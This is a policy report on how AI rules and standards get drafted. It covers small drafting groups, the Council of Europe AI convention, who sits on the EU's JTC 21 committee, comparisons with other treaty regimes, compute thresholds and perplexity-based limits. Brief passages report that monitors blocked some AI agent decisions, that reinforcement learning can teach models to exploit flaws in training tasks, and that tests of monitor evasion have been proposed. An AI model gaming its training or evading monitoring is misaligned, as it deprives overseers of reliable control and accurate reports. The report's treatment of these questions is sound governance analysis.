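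The cases that finished fastest broadly match the model. Nobody could veto the code of practice or the arms treaties, the president in Cancún overruled the only objector, and the codec compromise gave both sides what they most wanted. The EU's drafting groups had to satisfy working groups, national bodies and the Commission, and their texts were still unfinished.

But the table can't show that these differences caused the speed. The periods start at different points, and some groups, such as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, built on years of earlier work. The products differ too, since opponents concede less by accepting a voluntary code than a treaty. Copenhagen is missing because the plenary did not adopt the text, which leaders had written in days. Leaving out texts that members rejected makes fast methods look better than they are.

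Selection also biases the comparison, because chairs tend to appoint small groups when talks are already late. Suppose an ordinary draft takes two years and a difficult one takes four, and a small group saves a quarter of the time on any draft. If chairs give small groups only the difficult drafts, those will take three years and the rest will take two. Anyone comparing the averages would conclude that small groups make drafting take 50 per cent longer. The bias can also run the other way. If a chair appoints a group only once the members are close to agreement, the group will get credit for a deal that was about to happen anyway.

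### What data would settle the matter

A standards body with many late drafts could run a fair test by choosing at random which ones go to a small group. It would record how long each draft takes to get final approval and count rejected drafts as failures. It should also check how soon members need to correct the published standard, since a group could save time by leaving problems for the next edition. To test the model, it would also need to record the number of rival texts, who could block them, and the number of disputed comments.

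If members won't accept a lottery, a fixed rule could provide nearly as good a test. For example, a committee could appoint a group for every draft more than twelve months late, and researchers could compare drafts just over that limit with drafts just under it. The two sets should be similarly difficult, as long as nobody can change a draft's official start date.

The IETF probably has the best existing records. In *Analysing Internet Standards Data*, Perkins, Castro and colleagues (2026) describe a public database with the dates of revisions, reviews and changes of status, along with millions of archived emails. Researchers could use these to identify drafts that began in design teams and compare them with others from the same working group. But Perkins and colleagues warn that informal negotiation and influence are hard to observe in such records. JTC 21's projects would be harder to study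 because they are confidential.

Under a 2014 decision, CEN shortened the enquiry from five months to three and made the formal vote optional, according to its *BT Actions to Speed Up the Development of European Standards*. CEN and CENELEC are due to make direct publication, without that vote, the default in early 2027. Comparing drafts that finish their enquiry just before and just after this change could show how much time the final vote takes, and whether more national bodies vote no at the enquiry because they expect no later vote. The comparison would not isolate the effect of small groups, because the change applies to all drafts, regardless of who writes them.

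## Who loses a say when a small group drafts

A drafting group saves time partly by involving fewer people, and those left out may lose influence over the text. Campaign groups complained of this in 2023, when the governments writing the Council of Europe's AI convention closed the drafting to observers. The final rule on private companies was weaker than the one in the first public draft, although the governments' positions probably explain most of the change. The EU's AI standards committee is more open, but campaigners object that large companies can afford to send more people to it.

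### The Council of Europe's closed group

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2022 its Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on a treaty about AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the talks. Civil society groups, companies and academics attended as observers. They could speak and suggest wording but not vote.

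In January 2023 the committee gave the drafting to a group open only to the EU and states that could become parties. Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to people who did not represent governments.

Negotiators often have good reason to want privacy. A delegation may not float a concession in front of campaigners or companies if the press could report it the next day. The chair of the autonomous weapons talks also held closed consultations. But privacy also protects a government that would be embarrassed to defend its position in public.

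Observers could still attend the plenary, which received the group's text, and could comment there and in writing. The committee also published several drafts. But observers could not hear why the drafters had changed a phrase or which delegation had wanted the change. A campaign group that sees only the new wording has to guess which government to lobby at home.

More than fifty states could take part in this drafting group, about twice as many as wrote the Copenhagen accord. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when governments exclude one kind of participant than of what happens when a few people write for everyone.

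### The rule on private companies

The chair prepared the first public draft with the committee's secretariat, and it covered both public and private uses of AI. By December 2023 the draft contained several options for the private sector. The United States and some other non-EU governments wanted the treaty's main duties to apply only to public bodies, or at least to let each state decide. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted companies covered.

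The Council of Europe adopted the convention's final text in May 2024. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Each government must also address the risks from other private activity, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

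Suppose a city uses software to allocate social housing and a private landlord uses similar software to screen tenants. A state that joins the convention must apply the convention's rules on transparency, oversight and remedies to the city. For the landlord, the state could rely on existing consumer law, or perhaps on guidance, if it considers that enough to meet the convention's aims.

### Did the closed door change the text?

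The rule weakened after observers left the drafting, which fits the campaigners' complaint. But the first draft was the chair's proposal, and governments had not yet agreed to any of it. They would have bargained over its scope wherever they met. The compromise also falls roughly midway between the known positions of the EU and the United States, as one would expect when each wanted the other in the treaty.

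The result did not surprise observers either. In January 2024, two months before the last negotiating session, civil society groups published an open letter urging governments not to exempt companies. Governments had heard the objection when they settled the text, and they did not need the observers' consent.

Closing the group may still have made some difference. Governments' positions became widely known only late in the talks, which left campaigners little time to pressure ministers. If observers had been in the room from the start, a few delegations might have found it uncomfortable to argue for a year that companies should be exempt from the main duties. The observers' presence would probably have been more likely to sway a wavering government than the United States, which had a firm view.

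Exclusion probably matters more for details that no government cares much about. An observer who knows how people challenge automated decisions can point out a gap in a clause, and delegates may fix it immediately because nobody has a reason to refuse. In a closed group, the gap may go unnoticed. Researchers could test this by comparing which of the observers' written suggestions made it into the text before and after January 2023, separating the clauses that divided governments from those that did not.

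### Where the convention stands

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. Its signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Canada, Israel and the United States, according to European Interest. The convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

In 2026 the European Parliament consented to the EU joining the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest described the convention as a global baseline and the AI Act as a higher standard, so the convention's weaker rule on companies should change little inside the EU, but it matters more in countries without such a law. The United States obtained much of the flexibility it wanted, but its signature does not oblige it to ratify.

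### Who sits on the EU's standards committee

No rule keeps campaigners out of JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act standards. But Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies dominate the committee.

The committee does not publish a list of its members, and its secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, where members often discuss their work and tag one another, and found 143 people who claimed to be involved.

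| Affiliation | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Most European companies had one identified representative, while Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four current employees each.

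This list includes only committee members who advertise their committee work. Consultants have a commercial reason to do so and a civil servant may have none, so the list could overstate the share of consultants. Nobody can say by how much without the full membership list.

The committee's own spring 2025 survey seems to show the opposite. ETUC reported that 146 of the 195 eligible members and observers replied, and warned that the replies might not be fully representative. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. In January 2025, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

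Both counts could be accurate. The Commission did not define "independents", and a self-employed consultant might well choose that label. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list were counted as independents, corporations alone would be a minority on that list too. So the disagreement may be mostly about how to classify consultants, who do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

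The missing replies also make the other groups' share uncertain. "More than half" of the 146 people who replied means at least 74. If all 49 people who did not reply worked for industry, the other groups' share could be as low as 38 per cent. The size of the committee is unclear too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, put it at more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, perhaps because it counted people whom the survey left out.

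### How numbers turn into influence

National standards bodies, not companies, vote on a European standard, so having more people on the committee does not directly give companies more votes. But a working group writes the draft by consensus, and having more people can help there. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Its employees can then appear in several delegations.

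An expert with long experience of AI standards, who asked not to be named, described a meeting where people from seven countries gave much the same opinion and turned out to have the same manager. Participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so a chair looking for broad agreement could mistake one company's view for that of seven countries.

Companies can also supply the text that a draft starts from. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, said that a draft often begins as an empty page with a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company spends on compliance.

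These accounts come from interviews with critics and insiders, and they are better evidence of opportunities for influence than of how much influence anyone had. Other interests also hold important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, according to the European Commission, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

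Companies also know how AI systems are built and tested, and they will have to apply the standards. The Commission defended the companies' central role on these grounds. These are good reasons to include companies, but they don't settle how many seats companies should have or whether others should know whom they represent.

### What the Ombudsman found

Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She opened an inquiry on 26 September, separate from her inquiry into the code of practice.

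The complainant wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, publish minutes and working documents, and do more to balance the interests represented. The complainant proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. In the letter that opened the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

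The Commission replied in February 2026 that it monitored the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in the committee, and the standards bodies had to report every six months, including on how they had involved small firms and societal groups. But the Commission did not know who the experts worked for. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person.

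The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to JTC 21, that requirement would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but publishing experts' employers would not require any of them to leave. The Commission also said that disclosure could affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. That concern applies far more to drafts and working papers than to a list of names and employers.

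The confidentiality rule for participants is narrower than critics suggested. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted it as a commitment not to reveal the identity or affiliation of other participants. The full sentence, which the Commission quoted, applies when someone uses information from a meeting and that information is not in the official minutes. It also allows disclosure with prior consent. The rule resembles the Chatham House rule and would not obviously stop the organisations from publishing a membership list. However, a source at a non-profit understood the rules as forbidding any discussion of who was on the committee.

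Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and she made several suggestions.

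Two days later the European Ombudsman announced the result as a request to the Commission to increase transparency. This is consistent with her finding, since an institution can follow the rules and still improve. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and she has no powers over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. But the Commission has some leverage over them. It could probably ask for a breakdown of members by interest in the reports it already receives, or make that breakdown a condition of its next standardisation request.

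### Two court rulings

Private experts have written technical standards for more than a century, with little public interest in who they were. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this practice harder to defend.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over faulty building material. The court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it, so the court could interpret it. It relied partly on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and checking that the final draft complies with the request.

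In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were protected by copyright. The court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

Together, the rulings support the argument that if a standard is part of the law, the experts who write it are helping to make law, so the public has a stronger claim to know who they are and whom they represent. The AI Act strengthens this claim because its standards also concern fundamental rights. Deciding how much bias a hiring system may have, for example, is partly a political decision, unlike testing whether a toy catches fire.

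The rulings do not go as far as the complainant wanted. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Anjinho noted that the court had ruled on finished standards, but not on whether the public interest also requires access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not. It says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

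The public's right to see a standard is therefore strongest after the public can no longer influence the wording. No AI Act standard had reached that point when the Commission replied to the inquiry, but Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's update, noted that the quality management standard since has. The 2024 ruling gives the public a strong argument for free access to that standard's text, but a court would have to decide in a separate case whether the ruling's reasoning also covers the minutes.

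According to ETUC, anyone in a member country can comment on the draft during the public enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a national government can formally object that it falls short of the law, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

Several project leaders objected to the October 2025 measures. Comments on an approved draft would have waited for the next edition, which would have made the enquiry less useful to outsiders. A small group does less harm to outsiders if they can still change its draft afterwards.

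On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which Parliament and the national governments still have to consider. The regulation would increase transparency, help small firms take part, make some standards cited in EU law free to read, and cut the average development time from about six years to four (Eversheds Sutherland, *Commercially Connected Shorts*, 2026).

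### Paying to attend or waiting to be picked

In a proposal published by the University of Birmingham, Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw argue that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests at the expense of people's rights. They are criticizing the normal committee process, in which anyone may apply to take part through a national body. Defenders of small groups can use the same evidence to argue that the people who take part in open committees are mainly those who can pay to do so.

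Taking part in standards work can mean paying a membership fee to a national body, travelling to meetings and working on drafts for several years. Many governments do little to help. In July 2024, eight of the fourteen EU governments that answered a survey had no contact person for small firms, societal groups or academics who wanted to join national standards work, according to the High-Level Forum on Standardisation's *Annexes survey results* (2024). Four had a contact person for all these groups, and two had one for only some of them.

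The EU pays for some groups to take part. According to the European Commission, it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 for work on all standards, not only AI. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. The money has helped ANEC cover every working group. ECOS gets more than ETUC but mostly monitors the AI work without joining technical discussions, because organisations that follow many subjects have to choose among them.

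A small group can avoid some of this by reserving seats, for example one each for large companies, small firms, consumers, workers and researchers, and paying members' expenses. A company then couldn't gain influence by sending more employees. In Cancún, the conference president paired ministers from developed and developing countries for a similar reason.

A small group doesn't guarantee this balance, though. Ten people picked at random from Corporate Europe Observatory's list would have a 37 per cent chance of including nobody from civil society. The boards' criterion in October 2025 was that experts already be active, which might have produced a worse result, because the most active people are often those whose employers pay for their participation.

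Reserved seats also put a heavy burden on the people who fill them. A single consumer representative cannot know every use of AI or attend two meetings at once. Whoever appoints the group can also choose a representative who rarely objects. And people outside a drafting group can still influence it. The AI Office chose writers without financial interests in AI companies for its code of practice, but then gave model providers separate workshops with those writers.

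A balanced small group that discloses its members and their employers seems fairer than an open committee that keeps both confidential. An unbalanced small group is probably worse than either, because outsiders have fewer chances to notice what it leaves out. A group's size matters less to fairness than who appoints the drafters, who pays them and whether others can still amend the text.

### Whether the text suffers

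No study has compared AI standards or treaties written by small groups with similar ones written in the open. The Council of Europe's drafts show how one rule changed but not what would have happened with observers present. Because JTC 21's drafts are confidential, outsiders cannot trace a clause back to the interests that proposed it.

Having the most people on the committee did not always decide the result, which is indirect evidence against the simplest version of the capture argument. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee when Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed him, said global companies wanted European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. On quality management they did not get their way, because the committee wrote a separate European standard and the Commission rejected the international one. This outcome may reflect the Commission's supervision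 more than the balance of the committee.

Wide participation did not guarantee good drafts either. The Commission found faults in the committee's texts in February 2025, months before anyone proposed small drafting groups. When many people write a draft, they can end up with vague wording that they can all accept despite disliking it.

The committee revised the quality management standard after its failed enquiry, so researchers with access to the drafts from before and after could study what outsiders add. They could classify the changes and see which came from people outside the working group. If most changes were editorial, the enquiry added little of substance, but if many closed gaps in protection, publishing the first version to save time would have left those gaps in the standard.

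They would also need a measure of quality. CEN, CENELEC and the Commission already use a checklist to assess harmonised standards. Its criteria include whether a requirement leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether different people could repeat a test and get the same result. Reviewers could use this checklist to score drafts without knowing who wrote them.

The checklist would miss part of what worries the critics, because a standard can be clear, testable and faithful to the wording of the law and still require too little. In Shrishak's example, a company could complete every step a standard requires to find and reduce bias in its data, and its system could still discriminate. Researchers would have to follow compliant systems and record the harm they cause to find out whether including the excluded groups would have prevented such a result. Most of that work will have to wait until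 the high-risk rules apply.

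## How frontier AI differs from other technical regimes

For decades, governments have let small or expert bodies help change technical rules in civil aviation, ozone protection, shipping and finance without negotiating a new treaty each time. Frontier AI probably changes faster than any of these fields, but most of its other difficulties have a precedent in at least one of them. Its military value and the lack of an agreed measure of its danger are the hardest to fit into the older procedures.

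### Four procedures for changing a rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets the standards for international flights. Expert panels draft them, and a commission of technical specialists reviews the drafts and asks every member state for comments. The ICAO Council, made up of 36 states that the full membership elects every three years, then votes. Adopting a standard takes two thirds of the Council, or 24 states. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, the standard takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.

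A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, within sixty days if the Council has amended an existing standard. An aircraft whose certificate records a failure to meet the standard needs permission to enter another country. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council took twenty months to adopt a standard requiring airlines to track large passenger aircraft over oceans at least every 15 minutes, which applied from November 2018.

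Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can change it by adjustment or by amendment. Panels of scientific, environmental and technical experts assess the evidence at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the schedule for cutting a chemical that the protocol already covers. They must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as that majority includes most of the voting developing countries and most of the voting developed countries. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

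In September 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants. They moved the deadline for developing countries from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. The change took effect in May 2008. The parties agreed on it by consensus, although they could have voted.

Shipping has a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as agreement. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two thirds of the parties had to actively accept an amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect. Governments reversed the rule in a new convention in 1974. Two thirds of the parties present and voting at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, can now adopt a technical amendment, and the parties then have at least a year to object. The amendment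 fails if more than a third of them do, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors.

After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002 and used tacit acceptance to bring it into force in July 2004. But the procedure only helps once a text has enough votes to be adopted. In October 2025, the IMO's members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and other penalties, and the members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

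The Financial Stability Board, which has no founding treaty, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Members decide by consensus, and their standards have no legal force in a country until it writes them into its own rules. Members also commit to peer review, in which officials from other countries examine how a member has applied a standard and publish their findings. In November 2015 the board set a minimum for the capital and debt that the largest banks must hold to absorb losses. The first stage began in January 2019, and that July the board reported that all the banks then covered had met it.

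| Regime | Who adopts a change | What a hold-out can do |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Two thirds of a 36-member council | File a difference |
| Ozone | All parties, by a double majority if consensus fails | Comply or leave the protocol |
| Shipping | Two thirds of the parties voting | Object and stay exempt |
| Finance | A small membership, by consensus | Block the standard, or fail to apply it and face criticism |

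Only the ICAO Council and the Financial Stability Board are small bodies that adopt rules themselves. In the ozone and shipping regimes, experts do the preparatory work and the plenary decides. These cases are therefore better evidence for making rules easy to amend than for having a few people write them.

### Speed of change

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one number, grew almost twice as fast in two recent years as in the two before. Progress may have accelerated again since then. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had investigated Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a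 range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The procedures for updating older technical regimes look slow beside frontier AI development. An amendment to shipping rules needs six months' notice, at least a year for objections and six more months before it applies, so it takes at least two years even if no government objects. An adjustment to ozone controls takes at least a year. By then, developers may have replaced the models that the drafters had in mind.

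Fast change favours a small group, especially one that can adopt a rule as well as write it, but it also makes errors more likely. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that several jurisdictions were preparing laws on the assumption that better models come from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Developers were already improving models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. A small group that works quickly could build a similar assumption into its text, with fewer people to question it.

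Aviation has had to act quickly too. In February 2016 the ICAO Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because of the fire risk, and the ban took effect less than six weeks later. The Council could move this fast because it keeps detailed instructions on dangerous goods in a separate document, which it can change without the full procedure for a standard. An AI treaty could keep thresholds and test methods in a similar document.

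### A few firms and two countries

A small group can more easily include everyone who matters when few developers build the most capable models. On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They also promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord created no legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it named no common auditor or single testing method.

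The accord created a small drafting group, but the members are the companies that its standards will cover. The group has no plenary of governments or affected groups that could reject the result, and no Chinese company takes part.

China's absence limits how far American companies will go. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. It concluded that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubted that this would persuade Washington. Nobody she asked there could name a large enough lead, so better estimates may not settle the matter.

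Because computing power is concentrated in a few countries, an agreement is easier to draft, but a refusal by one of them does more damage. If governments copied the shipping rule but weighted objections by computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block an amendment alone.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals could not take effect until states responsible for two thirds of world consumption had joined. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, the main chemicals at issue, but it expected to sell substitutes. From 1990, richer countries also paid into a fund that covered developing countries' costs. An AI developer asked to stop at a capability limit has no substitute product to sell, so governments would need some other inducement.

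The concentration may not last. OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicted that models from around the world, including open ones that anyone can download, would increasingly approach today's frontier. A drafting group chosen from the current leaders would then need new members. ICAO handles this by electing its Council every three years.

### Evidence held by the regulated companies

Outsiders can test a released model, but only the developer knows how it trained the model and what its unreleased models can do. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures of the pace of AI development, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reported the company's first figures, which nobody outside the company could have produced. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 decisions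 by AI agents working inside the company. In one week of July, safety work took up 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development.

Even when a company gives evaluators access, they may not be able to publish what they find. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Developers also lack information about one another's safety practices. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman complained that they increasingly made safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

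A company is more likely to show trade secrets to ten people bound by confidentiality than to 193 delegations, which gives a small group an advantage. But the plenary then has to trust the group's conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them. This is harder to accept than a negotiated compromise, which delegates can at least judge by reading the text.

Regulators in other fields also depend on companies for evidence. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, a US congressional committee found that Boeing had withheld from the regulator crucial information about the aircraft's flight-control software. Bank supervisors reduce this dependence with legal powers to examine a bank's books on its premises. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something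 similar for AI, a federal law that would give independent assessors employee-level access inside companies.

The ozone regime had better evidence from outside the industry than frontier AI regulators have. British scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985 with instruments on the ground in Antarctica, and they didn't need any manufacturer's permission. Outside researchers have no equivalent way to study a frontier AI model that a company keeps to itself.

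### Military value

Governments made several older regimes possible by leaving their armed forces out. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, and the convention on safety at sea exempts warships. The Montreal Protocol restricts production and trade, so armed forces could keep using stored halon, which damages the ozone layer, in fire extinguishers. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

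Such an exemption works for ships because a destroyer and a container ship are different vessels. A frontier model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software can find them in an enemy's too. Limiting the civilian model's capabilities therefore also limits what its developer can offer its country's armed forces. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that national security gives countries a growing stake in the most capable systems.

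The secrecy around frontier AI hinders small-group drafting more than it helps. A few cleared officials can discuss secrets that a plenary could not, but their governments may still refuse to let foreign inspectors check compliance with a rule or let a council of other states tighten it.

Governments have accepted a simplified procedure for updating the lists of controlled chemicals in one military treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. A council of 41 states can recommend a change, which is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, all the parties decide. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, twenty months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, and the change took effect in June 2020. But these governments had already agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether. No such agreement exists on frontier AI, which the major powers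 want to keep developing.

### The EU's compute threshold

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can compare chemicals by their ozone-depleting potential, which measures how much a tonne of each damages the ozone layer relative to a tonne of a reference chemical. Regulators have no such measure for AI models, so they use substitutes. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

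The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is exceptionally safe, which the Commission can accept or reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from its Scientific Panel. In such cases, the Commission considers other criteria, such as test results and the number of business users.

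The Commission can update the Act's threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers from the legislators. It must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold applies throughout the EU. This process resembles tacit acceptance in shipping, but the wait is much shorter and objectors get no exemption. The amendment of July 2026 left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

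The Commission can easily change the threshold, but it still has to choose the number. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year. A model built in 2026 could then match the capability of one that took 10^25 operations in 2024 with a quarter of the computing power, well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover the newer model, but also many older, weaker ones that used as much computing power with less efficient methods.

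Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10^25. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 to exempt models of GPT-4's generation, most of the 2026 Claude models would also have avoided the presumption.

What to count is also disputed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* objected that regulators often leave out computing power used for reward models, synthetic data or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The AI Act's recitals include computing power used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, but not the computing power a model uses while answering. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield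 (2026) faced a related problem in defining which work a company would have to limit. They would rather count some harmless work than let companies relabel research to escape the limit.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve, but would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman prefer perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations.

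Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and gives a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76. Pachocki expected more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know which ones. He wanted developers to agree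 on a first limit and not cross it until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

A measure like perplexity should stay useful for longer than ordinary tests. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that scores on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, rose from 32.4 per cent for GPT-2 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Companies then stopped reporting them, because errors in the questions make it hard to score much above 93 per cent. Perplexity has no known limit of this sort in the range developers have reached, although Pachocki noted that nobody knows its lowest possible value.

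Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train it to solve problems and carry out tasks. The capability scores that IT之家 took from his article show the difficulty, because they come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

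| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz made a similar point about OpenAI's curve in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

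Kaplan also expected companies to game the measure. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to exploit any flaws in the training tasks to raise its score. He would combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results.

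The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already said that perplexity fails to capture reasoning, among other weaknesses, and he wanted other measurements too. Each company has mostly proposed measures that it already collects. OpenAI's published figures come from tests on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot repeat. The two companies' losses are not directly comparable because each tests on different data. A small neutral group could make the losses comparable by choosing a common dataset and keeping it secret from the developers.

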